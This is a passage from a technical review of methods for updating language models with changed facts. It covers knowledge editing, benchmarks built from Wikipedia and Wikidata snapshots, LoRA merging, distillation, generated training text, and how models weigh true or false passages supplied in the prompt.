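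GWalk, which Zhong, Lu and colleagues designed, stores edits as triples instead of sentences. The model turns the question into a starting subject and a list of relations, such as "head of government" and then "spouse". At each step, a program looks for a stored triple with a matching subject and relation, and if it finds none, the model answers from its own knowledge. This avoids some of MeLLo's strange mistakes. Asked for the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated, a model using MeLLo first correctly identified the country as India. The search then returned an invented edit placing the origin of Carnatic music in Poland, and the model next generated a question about Poland's capital.

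Such mistakes are a form of bleedover, even though the weights never change. With the edits for 100 MQuAKE-T questions in memory, Mistral 7B using MeLLo correctly answered 59% of those questions but only 7% of the rest. Using GWalk, it correctly answered 47% of those questions and 46% of the rest. With every edit in memory, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 using GWalk answered 83% to 86% correctly, but these models are newer, and their training data probably already included many of the changes.

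### How WikiBigEdit turns snapshots into questions

A deployed model would need thousands of updates a week, far more than MQuAKE-T contains. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit to test updating on that scale. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs from eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024, with between 26,790 and 121,754 pairs in each. An automated pipeline builds it in seven steps:

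1. It downloads a new Wikidata snapshot and compares it with the previous one, separating new or changed triples from unchanged ones.
2. It removes circular triples, names in non-Roman characters, single characters, names that run to more than about five words, and every case where one subject and relation have several objects. The last rule would exclude Ronaldo's teams.
3. It matches each change with a fact that has a similar subject and relation but a different object, to test for bleedover.
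4. It looks for two changed triples where the object of one is the subject of the other, and joins them into a chain. About 3.9% of the changed triples can be joined this way.
5. GPT-3.5 turns the single triples into questions and answers, and GPT-4o mini does the same for the chains, leaving out the middle entity.
6. GPT-4o mini rewords each direct question in two ways, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such as a pirate, a detective or a caveman.
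7. A final filter removes questions that give away the answer or fail to mention the subject or relation.

This produces five tests: the original direct questions, plain rewordings, character versions, chained questions, and similar facts that should stay the same.

WikiBigEdit's pipeline has no rule for separating facts that changed from old facts that were recorded late. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and another asks which continent Krasnodar is in. Only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, have a date, and many of those dates fall before the interval in which the change appeared. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model learns a large stream of facts, many of them old.

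Thede and colleagues built their chained questions only from changed triples, so the model would have received both facts before the test. In one of their examples, podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod. The spouse question instead combines a new fact about Sunak's office with an older one about his marriage. A high score on WikiBigEdit's chains would show that a model can combine two facts it has just received, but not that a new fact changes conclusions drawn from older knowledge. Some chains may also make little sense. One example question that Thede and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini to imitate is who owns "the instance of Intelligent Land Investments", with the answer "entrepreneur".

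### Collapse after a few hundred edits

Thede and colleagues applied the first 10,000 updates to Llama 2 7B. Accuracy fell almost to zero within about 250 edits with ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME (a version of ROME designed to withstand repeated use). At the rate of the first interval, 250 changes accumulate in roughly four hours.

ROME's formula suggests a reason. One edit moves the output for an unrelated key *q* by a small fraction *g* of the correction. After *n* edits, these shifts add up:

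Wₙq = Wq + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Here *dᵢ* is the correction from edit *i* and *gᵢ* is the fraction of it that reaches *q*. If every *g* is 0.01 and the corrections are equally large but point in unrelated directions, the total grows with the square root of *n* and matches one full correction only after 10,000 edits. The actual collapse came much sooner, so the errors probably compound as each new correction is calculated from a matrix that earlier edits have already distorted.

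Another experiment with MEMIT fits this explanation. When it wrote all 10,000 updates in a single batch, the model did not collapse, although its accuracy was lower than before the updates. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch went well, but later ones made the model collapse. Using a single batch isn't a practical solution, because changes in the world don't arrive all at once.

Newer methods can keep the edited facts and still damage the model. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B. ROME and MEMIT retained less than 5% of the edited facts on each of three datasets. AlphaEdit, which restricts each weight change to better protect existing knowledge, retained between 71% and 98%. But AlphaEdit's edits also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam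 covering many subjects, from 68% to 37%, and on the trivia test TriviaQA from 52% to 4%. Jung and colleagues avoided this damage with LightEdit, which stores edits outside the model, selects the relevant ones for each question and makes the first word piece of the old answer less likely. It got at least 95% of the edited facts right and left the MMLU score at 68%.

WISE also avoids a collapse. It stores adapted copies of weight matrices and uses them when a question seems to concern an edit. In tests by Thede and colleagues, it did about as well as retrieval with fewer than 500 updates. Its accuracy then declined steadily, falling to the unedited model's level by 10,000 updates. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on all five tests.

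### Low-rank fine-tuning and merging

Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than the specialised editing methods once Thede and colleagues limited how much it could change the model. They did this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original matrix *W* and trains only an addition, *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. At a rank of 4, the setting that worked best, *B* and *A* together contain only 32,768.

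Thede and colleagues trained the additions on each interval's question-answer pairs in turn. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then sank towards its starting level or below. They got better results by merging after each interval, which means taking a weighted average of the weights before and after training:

W_new = 0.75W + 0.25(W + BA) = W + 0.25BA

The model therefore keeps only a quarter of each interval's change, and the next interval starts from the resulting weights. Averaging the old and new weights equally produced larger gains at first but more forgetting later. With the 75/25 split, the model forgot very little, and later training sometimes improved its answers about earlier updates.

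The next table compares both versions with retrieval. The figures are averages over Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and xGen 7B.

| Test | No update | LoRA | LoRA with merging | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original direct questions | 45% | 53% | 63% | 97% |
| Plain rewordings | 43% | 47% | 58% | 84% |
| Character versions | 38% | 39% | 53% | 73% |
| Chained questions | 40% | 37% | 47% | 49% |
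| Similar facts | 45% | 38% | 56% | 54% |

Mistral lowers the plain LoRA averages because its training failed. It scored 29% on the direct questions, while the other four models scored between 52% and 63%.

The scores before any update are high for a list of facts meant to be new, partly because many of the facts are old. But Thede and colleagues also report that the models left 82% of the questions "unsolved", which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 45%. The two figures would be consistent if the accuracy includes partial credit, as in the lenient scoring that Yang and colleagues criticised.

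### Why retrieval fails on chains

The retrieval system stores every question-answer pair and represents each question as a vector. For each new question, it finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and puts them, with their answers, before the new question. The memory contains the original direct questions word for word, so the system got its 97% by looking them up. Reworded questions are a better test. Thede and colleagues report 78.64% accuracy on these in their main text, but 82% to 86% for the individual models in their detailed results. By either figure, retrieval did far better than any change to the weights, though it took roughly twice the computing time per answer. Its accuracy on older updates slipped as the memory filled with similar entries.

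Retrieval had much less effect on chained questions. The main text describes its accuracy as close to the level before the updates, while the detailed results show gains of 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Even those gains are weak evidence that the models combined the new facts, because accuracy on similar facts, which the updates were not supposed to affect, rose by about as much. The retrieved examples may have shown the models what kind of answer to give, although some of the similar facts may also have been in the memory.

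The search found both facts for only about 10% of the chained questions. It retrieved the first fact for fewer than half of them and the second even less often, probably because the questions don't name the entity that connects the two facts. For example, a question about which company makes the product that podcasts are named after resembles the stored question about the origin of the word "podcast". It has much less in common with "Who manufactures the iPod?" because it never mentions the iPod.

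In a smaller experiment, Thede and colleagues varied the number of retrieved entries from 1 to 100. Retrieving more entries improved accuracy on chains somewhat, but 100 entries took three times as long to process as one. MeLLo and GWalk deal with the missing name more directly, because once the model has answered the first sub-question with "iPod", it can use that name in the next search. Thede and colleagues searched only once per question, so their result doesn't show how step-by-step retrieval would perform on WikiBigEdit.

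When the prompt contained both facts, these five models' accuracy stayed close to what they achieved with only the first, so better search wouldn't be enough. Thede and colleagues suggest that the models would need training to combine retrieved facts.

### Training models to combine facts

Two later experiments support that suggestion, though both use invented changes. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses ReCoE, a set of questions that require operations such as comparing, counting or sorting, to compare ways of updating Llama 3.1. Training on multi-hop questions gave an average accuracy of 77.9%, against 65.0% for training on single-fact questions and 27.5% for ROME. The gap between ROME and multi-hop training was widest on sorting questions, where they scored 20.2% and 78.0%.

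*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) puts the new facts in the prompt, sometimes with one or two irrelevant facts for each relevant one, and trains the model to reason through them in explicit steps. Qwen2.5 7B trained this way scored 90.2% on MQuAKE's 3,000 questions about invented changes. That score is suspiciously high. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that 672 of the original questions leave out part of the chain, so a model that relied on the wording of the questions should struggle to get much beyond 78%. The model probably got some answers right by following the supplied facts as far as they led, rather than relying on the question's wording, which wouldn't work if the prompt contained hundreds of updates.

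Models without this special training do worse, even when they can reason at length before answering. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested eight models on three kinds of multi-step problem, including 500 questions built from Wikidata as of September 2025. One example is the question of where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model that still gives Sunak as prime minister has to switch to Keir Starmer, then find Starmer's spouse and her birthplace. The Wikidata questions need four facts on average, and the model may lack several of them.

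Feng and colleagues first asked each model about every fact separately, ten times, and counted a fact as known if the most common answer was right. They then supplied only the facts the model didn't know, which avoided the search problem in WikiBigEdit. Across the three kinds of problem, the extra facts helped surprisingly little and sometimes made the answers worse than no help. Performance fell further when the prompt also contained updates meant for other questions. The models sometimes ignored a supplied fact, and sometimes used it correctly but made a mistake in a later step. The strongest model tested was probably o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, so the results may be too pessimistic for the leading models of late 2026.

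## Training on the changed articles

Most of the updates described so far give the model a single sentence or a question with its answer. A changed Wikipedia passage about Rishi Sunak's appointment may also name his wife, his party and his predecessor, so a model trained on it could learn some of the consequences along with the fact. Researchers first trained models on the passages that differ between two Wikipedia snapshots, and later on text that language models write about a change.

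### Training only on what changed

In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) compared monthly snapshots of English Wikipedia from August to December 2021. Their program keeps the full text of any article missing from the older snapshot. In other articles, it keeps a whole paragraph if none of its sentences were in the older version, and only the new or altered sentences if some were. Each month this left about 350 million tokens from 300,000 articles, out of 4.6 billion tokens in 6.3 million articles. The result leaves out deleted text, so it doesn't show which old sentences were withdrawn.

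The test questions, or probes, come from Wikidata snapshots of the same months. A triple counts as unchanged if both snapshots contain it. It counts as changed if the newer snapshot has a relation or an object that the older one lacks for that subject. Jang and colleagues didn't use dates, and they acknowledge that some "changes" are old facts added late. They kept a changed triple only if its subject's article was among the changed text and mentioned the object. This check and a few filters, such as a limit on name length, cut the first month's candidates from 1.2 million to 1,776.

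Jang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, on the August snapshot. They then updated one copy each month with the differences and another with the whole new snapshot. They scored each copy by its perplexity on the probes:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 300 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better.

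| Monthly training | Hours per update | Changed facts, first update | Unchanged facts, first update | Changed facts, fourth update | Unchanged facts, fourth update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 365 | 386 | 452 | 357 |
| Whole snapshot | 24 | 360 | 379 | 435 | 381 |
| Differences only | 2.5 | 284 | 409 | 365 | 392 |
| Differences mixed with older articles | 6 | 275 | 338 | 323 | 314 |
| Differences, with the old weights frozen and new layers added | 2 | 297 | 340 | 375 | 334 |

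Training on the differences between snapshots taught the model far more about changed facts than training on whole snapshots, and took about a tenth of the time. The whole snapshots hardly helped, perhaps because the changed passages made up less than 8% of the text. But after every update, the model trained only on differences did worse on unchanged facts than the model with no further training. Freezing the original weights and adding new layers prevented this forgetting after all four updates, while mixing in older articles prevented it only after the first and fourth.

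These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 Large is very small by current standards, and the perplexities are so high because each probe is just a subject, relation and object strung together. The probes also never compare the new answer with the old one, and none is a dependent question. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result on forgetting. It trained six models on newer web text, and five improved even on questions about events before their training cutoffs. This is probably because a new web crawl collects many old pages again, which has much the same effect as mixing in older articles. OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 1B gained more on recent events than the Llama models, whose original training used more text, though other differences between the models could explain this.

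### New facts and replaced facts

TemporalWiki's scores don't separate changed triples that add a fact from those that replace one. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that does, EvolvingQA, which uses the monthly Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023. GPT-3.5 generated 198,109 questions about new information, 49,504 about passages that stayed the same during that period, and 23,283 about facts that a revision had replaced.

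For a replaced fact, GPT-3.5 received the old and new passages, judged whether the facts differed, and wrote one question with an outdated answer and an updated one. In the example it was given to imitate, the outdated answer was that Alaska would be the world's 16th largest country if independent, and the updated answer, from a month later, was 17th. Alaska's size presumably didn't change in that month, so even this example looks like a correction rather than a real change.

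Kim and colleagues trained T5-large, which has 737 million weights, on each month's changed passages in turn, hiding names and dates for the model to fill in. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over the six monthly results.

| Method | Unchanged facts | New facts | Replaced facts: updated answer | Replaced facts: outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
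| Training all weights | 3.4% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| LoRA | 4.4% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Retrieval | 40.4% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that further training fails to replace outdated facts, and the last two columns support that conclusion. Even after training with LoRA, the low-rank method that worked best on WikiBigEdit, the model gave the outdated answer about as often as the updated one. When it had to choose between the two, it chose the outdated one more than half the time.

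The table is weak evidence that new facts are easier to learn than replacements. The model already scored twice as high on new facts as on replacements before it was trained on them, partly because some questions give the answer away. One asks for the name of the railway station in Niimi where three lines meet, and the answer is Niimi Station. Training with LoRA then raised both scores by a third of a percentage point.

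Kim and colleagues separately measured the size of each passage's gradient, which shows how strongly the passage would change the weights. It was considerably smaller for passages with replaced facts than for passages with new ones, and often close to zero. They suggest that a passage in which only a detail has changed looks so much like the old version that the model has little to learn from it. Accuracy was lowest for numbers and dates. When all the weights were trained, it was near zero on replaced ones in every month.

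Retrieval gave the updated answer five times as often as the outdated one. Kim and colleagues warn that their questions often repeat the wording of the passage, which makes the search unusually easy.

### Invented news about real companies

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tests what follows from a change, which neither benchmark does. It uses invented updates so that the dataset will still work on future models. The dataset, Knowledge Update Playground, contains one update for each of 1,000 real entities, including people, companies and laws. For each update, GPT-4o invented a sequence of events that would lead to the change, then wrote five news articles describing it. Only about 10% of the updates swap one name or number for another. The rest change the whole statement. In one, the UN climate conferences become ceremonial and countries negotiate in smaller groups instead.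 Li and Goyal kept an update only if the models they were testing judged the old fact true and the new one false.

Li and Goyal mixed the invented articles with about 48 real news stories per entity, so the updates take up only 6% of the training text. Of the 6,260 questions, 6,200 are direct and the other 60 are dependent questions, which they call indirect. In their introductory example of the difference, a model learns from the articles that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia, but still recommends H&M to someone who wants to go shopping in Moscow.

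Li and Goyal suspect that a trained model stores both facts and falls back on the old one when a question resembles its original training text. Their remedy, memory conditioned training, tries to link the new fact to what the model already associates with the entity. The model first writes a Wikipedia-style article about the entity from memory. During training, a random piece of this text, *m*, goes in front of each news passage, and only the words after it count towards the loss:

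loss = −Σ log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), summed over n > |m|,

where |m| is the length of the piece in tokens. At test time, the model writes down what it recalls before it answers.

In the hardest direct test, the model chooses among four statements, one of which is the old fact. Except when using retrieval, all the models in the table first wrote down what they recalled.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: new fact | Llama 3.1 8B: old fact | Mistral 7B: new fact | Mistral 7B: old fact |
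|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 87.6% | 2.7% | 91.8% |
| Articles | 17.3% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 88.3% |
| Articles and rewritten versions | 19.7% | 66.1% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Memory conditioned training | 45.1% | 45.4% | 34.5% | 57.8% |
| Retrieval, no further training | 82.2% | 15.9% | 74.5% | 20.8% |

Li and Goyal report a gain of up to 25.4%, which is the difference in percentage points between 19.7% and 45.1% for Llama. With Mistral, their method did worse than training on rewritten versions of the articles, such as Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. Much of the benefit depends on the recall step. Without it, Llama chose the new fact only 7.6% of the time after the same training.

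The results also suggest that perplexity may be an unreliable measure of learning. Memory conditioned training lowered the models' perplexity on the news articles, but perplexity was almost the same for articles whose questions the models answered correctly as for those whose questions they answered wrongly.

### How to score a list that should leave something out

The 60 indirect questions cover only updates that both models had identified correctly in the multiple-choice tests, so a failure can't simply mean that the model never learned the fact. Each question asks for a list and doesn't name the entity that changed. In one invented update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. When asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, a trained model listed the festival first.

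Li and Goyal checked whether each reply implied the new fact, the old fact or neither. They say every trained model implied the new fact less than 2% of the time, but their detailed results show 3.0% for Mistral trained on rewritten articles. The other five scores range from 0.3% to 1.8%.

These figures overstate the failure, because some correct answers would count as implying neither fact. For example, a list of Baillie Gifford's other events that left out the festival would be correct, but it wouldn't say that the festival has dropped its sponsors. Between 15% and 22% of replies implied neither fact, and an unknown share of them may have been correct.

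The share of replies that implied the old fact is a better measure, and it was still 78% to 85% after training. Li and Goyal give no figure for the untrained models, so it's unclear whether training reduced this share. The questions can be answered, since 70% of replies implied the new fact and 26% the old one when the right article was in the prompt.

### Learning from a copy that has the fact in its prompt

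Ordinary training on an article teaches a model to predict the article's words. Distillation instead teaches the model to respond as if the new fact were in its prompt. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, start with a one-sentence definition of something new, such as ChatGPT. A language model writes five continuations of the definition. Two copies of the model being updated then process each continuation. One copy, the teacher, has the definition in its prompt, and the other, the student, doesn't. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by reducing

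loss = average of KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student) over the tokens after the name "ChatGPT".

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If the definition doesn't affect the prediction of a word, the two copies already give it matching probabilities, and training hardly changes the student.

One test uses simple inferences. If *Dracula* is a horror series, a model should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared", not "athletic". GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, got 34.1% of these right before the update and 60.0% with the definition in the prompt. Distillation raised its score to 61.8% using continuations generated by GPT-Neo itself and 65.9% using continuations from GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on the definition raised the score to 57.7%, but it lowered accuracy on other entities by 15.9 points, compared with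 1.6 for distillation.

A harder test measures perplexity on real Wikipedia sentences about things that first appeared in 2022. Adding the definition to the prompt lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 31.0 to 21.9, and distillation achieved a little over half of that improvement.

The student apparently learned mostly from how the definition changed the teacher's predictions, rather than from any answers the continuations might have contained. When Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the continuations with ones written about other entities and put the right name in front, perplexity still fell to 26.7, compared with 25.3 for the proper continuations.

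These tests concern new entities, where the model has no old answer to replace. On 150 CounterFact edits, which replace true facts with invented ones, distillation made GPT-2 XL give the new object a higher probability than the old one in 79% of cases, while ROME did so in all 150.

### Distilling practice questions

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* uses distillation to train a model on questions that require the new fact. The model proposes older facts related to the update and writes questions that require both the old and new facts. For example, if the update makes Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's, one question is about the slogan of the company Sterling leads. The teacher answers the questions with a prompt that includes a background story about the change. The student learns to produce the same answers, usually without seeing the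 story.

One of the tests, FictBio, uses the same realistic kinds of change as MQuAKE-T but gives the offices to invented people with short biographies. These are the results for Qwen3 32B when it had to answer immediately.

| Method | MQuAKE-T questions | Questions needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning on rewordings of the direct question | 86.5% | 36.5% |
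| Distillation with direct questions | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Distillation with multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Plain fine-tuning did surprisingly well on the MQuAKE-T questions. The new officeholders are invented, so the model has no older knowledge of their spouses or birthplaces. Most of the questions therefore probably end with the new name, as in "Who is the head of government of the country Oxford is in?", which makes the first column poor evidence about the spouse question. The second column is more informative because the model has to connect several new facts. On that test, multi-hop practice scored twice as high as plain fine-tuning.

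### Writing out the implications

Other methods write out the consequences of a new fact and train on them. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) has a version of Qwen list what follows, directly or indirectly, from a passage. The model then trains on up to 30 of these statements together with the passage.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared several kinds of generated text using 75 made-up news items, each with five multiple-choice questions. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. In another, a man runs 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and a nearly direct question asks who the fastest man is.

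For each news item, Qwen2.5 models wrote about a thousand short training conversations, which contained paraphrases of the news, its implications, or questions that the model wrote and then answered with the news in its prompt. For the 14-billion-weight model, paraphrases made little difference, implications helped, and self-written questions helped most. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained on their own questions did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. The gap was wider for discoveries, records and political events, which are closer to the changes that Wikipedia covers.

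Park and colleagues also found that putting the news item in front of each practice question in the training text removed nearly all the benefit. They think the news makes the answer so easy to predict that training does little to make the model store it. News articles typically announce a change before discussing its consequences, so a model trained on them may learn those consequences poorly. Memory conditioned training also puts text in front of each passage, but that text comes from the model's old knowledge and so doesn't reveal the new fact.

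Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, generated text on a far larger scale. They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each one, then wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related, producing 455 million tokens. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about the sources, answered without access to them, from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain was 80% of the improvement the model got from having the source text available. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of text, whereas rephrasing the sources soon brought smaller gains.

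The experiment shows that variety helps a model learn what a text contains. It doesn't test propagation, because the books don't replace anything the model had learned and the questions are about the books themselves. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that generated questions and answers may also teach a model how to use its knowledge, but offers this only as a possible explanation of its results.

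### Are the answers already in the training text?

If a generated sentence names Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife, the spouse question becomes a direct test of that sentence, as happens with ChainEdit's extra edits. A good score may then mean that the model learned the sentence, not that it inferred the answer from Sunak's appointment.

Shi separated these possibilities by the position of the changed fact in a two-hop question. In 241 of 300 test cases for Qwen2.5 7B, the changed fact came last, so the right answer was the new object, which any training text about the update contains. After plain fine-tuning, the model answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. In the other 59 cases, the changed fact came first, as it does in the spouse question, and the answer was an older fact about the new object.

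CaKE's practice questions raised the score on the standard mix of questions by 4 to 7 percentage points compared with fine-tuning, but Shi found that all of the gain came from questions whose answers were already in CaKE's training text.

Shi also tested the distillation method from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, with about five practice questions per update. On questions where the changed fact came first, the method scored 34% to 38% across three models, compared with 30% for fine-tuning. Another method, BRACE, adds descriptions of the new object and known facts about it to the training text. Even after Shi removed any descriptions or facts that contained the test answer, BRACE scored 36% or 37%. These results suggest that practice teaches models slightly more than the practised answers, though the tests used models with seven or eight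 billion weights that had to answer without written reasoning. PropMEND, which trains a second network on dependent questions, also did much better with familiar relations than with new ones.

On this evidence, varied text improves propagation mostly because it already contains the related answers. That is still useful when a developer can guess what people will ask, since someone who wants to know the prime minister's spouse doesn't care whether the model inferred the answer or memorised it. But few generated texts would mention how an update affects a shopping list for Moscow or a list of Baillie Gifford's events.

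Covering more of these cases takes a lot of text. Yang and colleagues generated 350 tokens for every token in their sources. At that rate, one month of differences from TemporalWiki would grow to about 120 billion tokens, roughly 26 times as long as the whole English Wikipedia. This would cancel the savings from training only on what had changed.

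## Supplying the new fact in the prompt

Putting the new fact in the prompt was competitive with editing on WikiFactDiff and usually better on RippleEdits, but those prompts stated the fact with nothing to suggest it might be wrong. In a working system, the text comes from a search and may be wrong or out of date. When a passage contradicts the model's training, the model has to distinguish a real change in the world from a mistake in the passage.

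### True and false passages

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) test this decision in *When Facts Change* with a dataset called WikiRecentChanges. From a Wikidata snapshot of 3 December 2025, they took 2,380 facts dated to 2025 (2,350 in their appendix), such as a player's new team or a politician's new post. They added a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces and parents. The split is imperfect because the changed facts include 441 awards, which don't make an older answer false, and about a quarter of the stable facts concern political party, religion or citizenship, which can change.

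For each question, the model Qwen3 14B generated a plausible wrong answer and a passage of three or four sentences presenting it as fact. It also condensed the relevant Wikipedia article into a true passage of similar length, so that style would not reveal which passages were false.

The baseball player Juan Soto appears in both halves of the dataset. He joined the New York Mets for the 2025 season, but a model trained earlier may still place him at the San Diego Padres. The model should accept a passage that has him playing for the Mets, because players often change teams and the passage describes a time after the model's training cutoff. Soto was born in Santo Domingo, and the model should reject a passage that gives his birthplace as Havana, because birthplaces don't change.

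The other two combinations are less informative. A true passage about his birthplace matches what the model learned in training. A false passage placing him with the Chicago White Sox is as believable as the true one, so the fact that players change teams doesn't help distinguish them.

Wallat and colleagues told the models to judge whether the passage deserved trust and not to use it just because it was there. These are the results for the six models that write out their reasoning before answering:

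| Model | Changed facts: right with no passage | Changed facts: right with true passage | Stable facts: right with no passage | Stable facts: right with false passage | Stable facts: followed false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 4.4% | 68.0% | 35.0% | 13.5% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 5.5% | 83.2% | 33.9% | 5.0% | 94.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.4% | 78.5% | 38.2% | 8.1% | 91.3% |
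| Qwen3 8B | 7.8% | 80.5% | 42.8% | 11.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 51.5% | – | 27.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.5% | 63.7% | 57.0% | 33.6% | 57.8% |

When the prompt included a passage about a real change, the models usually answered in line with it. But they also followed most of the false passages. The two GPT-OSS models followed both kinds of passage least often. The scores with no passage are above zero partly because some changes, such as Soto's signing with the Mets in December 2024, became public before the cutoff.

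GPT-OSS-120B gave the passage's answer 63.7% of the time for true passages about changed facts, 60.6% for false passages about changed facts and 57.8% for false passages about stable facts. The last figure should have been far lower if the model had made much use of the difference between facts that can change, such as a person's team, and stable facts, such as a birthplace.

Even GPT-OSS-120B knew only 57% of the stable facts, and its accuracy on them fell to 33.6% when it read a false passage, so it often gave up an answer it had known. Believing a false passage is reasonable when a model doesn't know where someone was born, but Wallat and colleagues found that knowing the answer beforehand had little effect on whether a model accepted the passage.

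### Reasoning about change without acting on it

Wallat and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning and judge whether it used the likelihood of change to decide about the passage. The reasoning did so in 3% to 36% of answers about changed facts, depending on the model, and in at most 1.3% of answers about stable ones.

They then gave the models the current date and their training cutoffs, and asked them to consider whether the answer would change over time. When the fact had changed and the passage was true, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about change in 61% of its answers, up from 20%, and its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. The dates alone accounted for more than half of each gain. The other four models' accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 points. On stable facts with false passages, no model improved by even half a point.

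Wallat and colleagues split the reasoning into steps for two of the models to find where it fails. Based on the figures, these answers appear to have come from runs with the added instruction.

| Step in the written reasoning | Qwen3 8B: changed fact, true passage | Qwen3 8B: stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B: changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B: stable fact, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
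| Notices that the passage conflicts with its memory | 10.2% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| Considers whether the fact can change | 29.4% | 16.9% | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Uses this to accept or reject the passage | 25.3% | 3.1% | 62.9% | 3.5% |

Qwen3 8B's written reasoning seldom mentioned that a false passage contradicted the model's memory, although the model could answer half of the stable questions in this sample from memory. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning usually addressed whether a stable fact could change, but the model almost never used its conclusion to reject the passage. Wallat and colleagues conclude that smaller models miss the conflict, while larger ones detect it but don't act on it. This overstates what GPT-OSS-120B detected, which was fewer than half of the conflicts, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that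 produces the answer.

Both models reasoned about change less often when the passage was labelled as dating from 2025 than when it had no date. This is surprising because the label shows that the passage is newer than the models' training text.

### Are changeable facts easier to update?

Two papers from 2024 found that the kind of fact does affect whether a model accepts an update, but in opposite directions.

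*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) started with facts that a model already answered correctly and confidently. It replaced each answer with a random alternative, told the model to imagine that the new statement was true, and asked it to complete the same statement. For four of the six models, changeable facts were the easiest to update. Llama 2 gave the new answer for 72.5% of them, compared with 56.6% of facts that have one permanent answer. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors also distinguished changeable relations from permanent ones, with 74% to 89% accuracy on relations it had not seen. The models therefore seem to represent the difference, though the classifier's accuracy does not show whether they use it.

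In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) supplied passages from Wikipedia, replacing the right answer with a similar one in half the cases. Llama 2 Chat switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for static facts but only 61% for facts the researchers classed as temporal. They suggest that a model is less likely to adopt an update when its training text contained several competing answers.

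They also measured how far a passage shifts the model's answers as a whole. The model answers each question ten times without the passage and ten times with it, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The score is

persuasion = average of KL(pᵣ ‖ pᵤ) over all pairs of groups,

where pᵣ is the average word probabilities for a group of answers given without the passage, and pᵤ is the same for a group given with it. Llama 2 Chat scored 6.87 on static facts and 6.59 on temporal ones, a much smaller difference than in the share of answers that switched.

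Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies, confirmed both findings, and then applied each study's measure to the other's data. Their results for Llama 2 Chat were:

| Data | Measure | Permanent facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | MuLan's: new answer after "Imagine that" | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MuLan | DynamicQA's: switched to the passage's answer | 70.4% | 79.5% |
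| DynamicQA | DynamicQA's: switched to the passage's answer | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | MuLan's: new answer after "Imagine that" | 44.3% | 26.6% |

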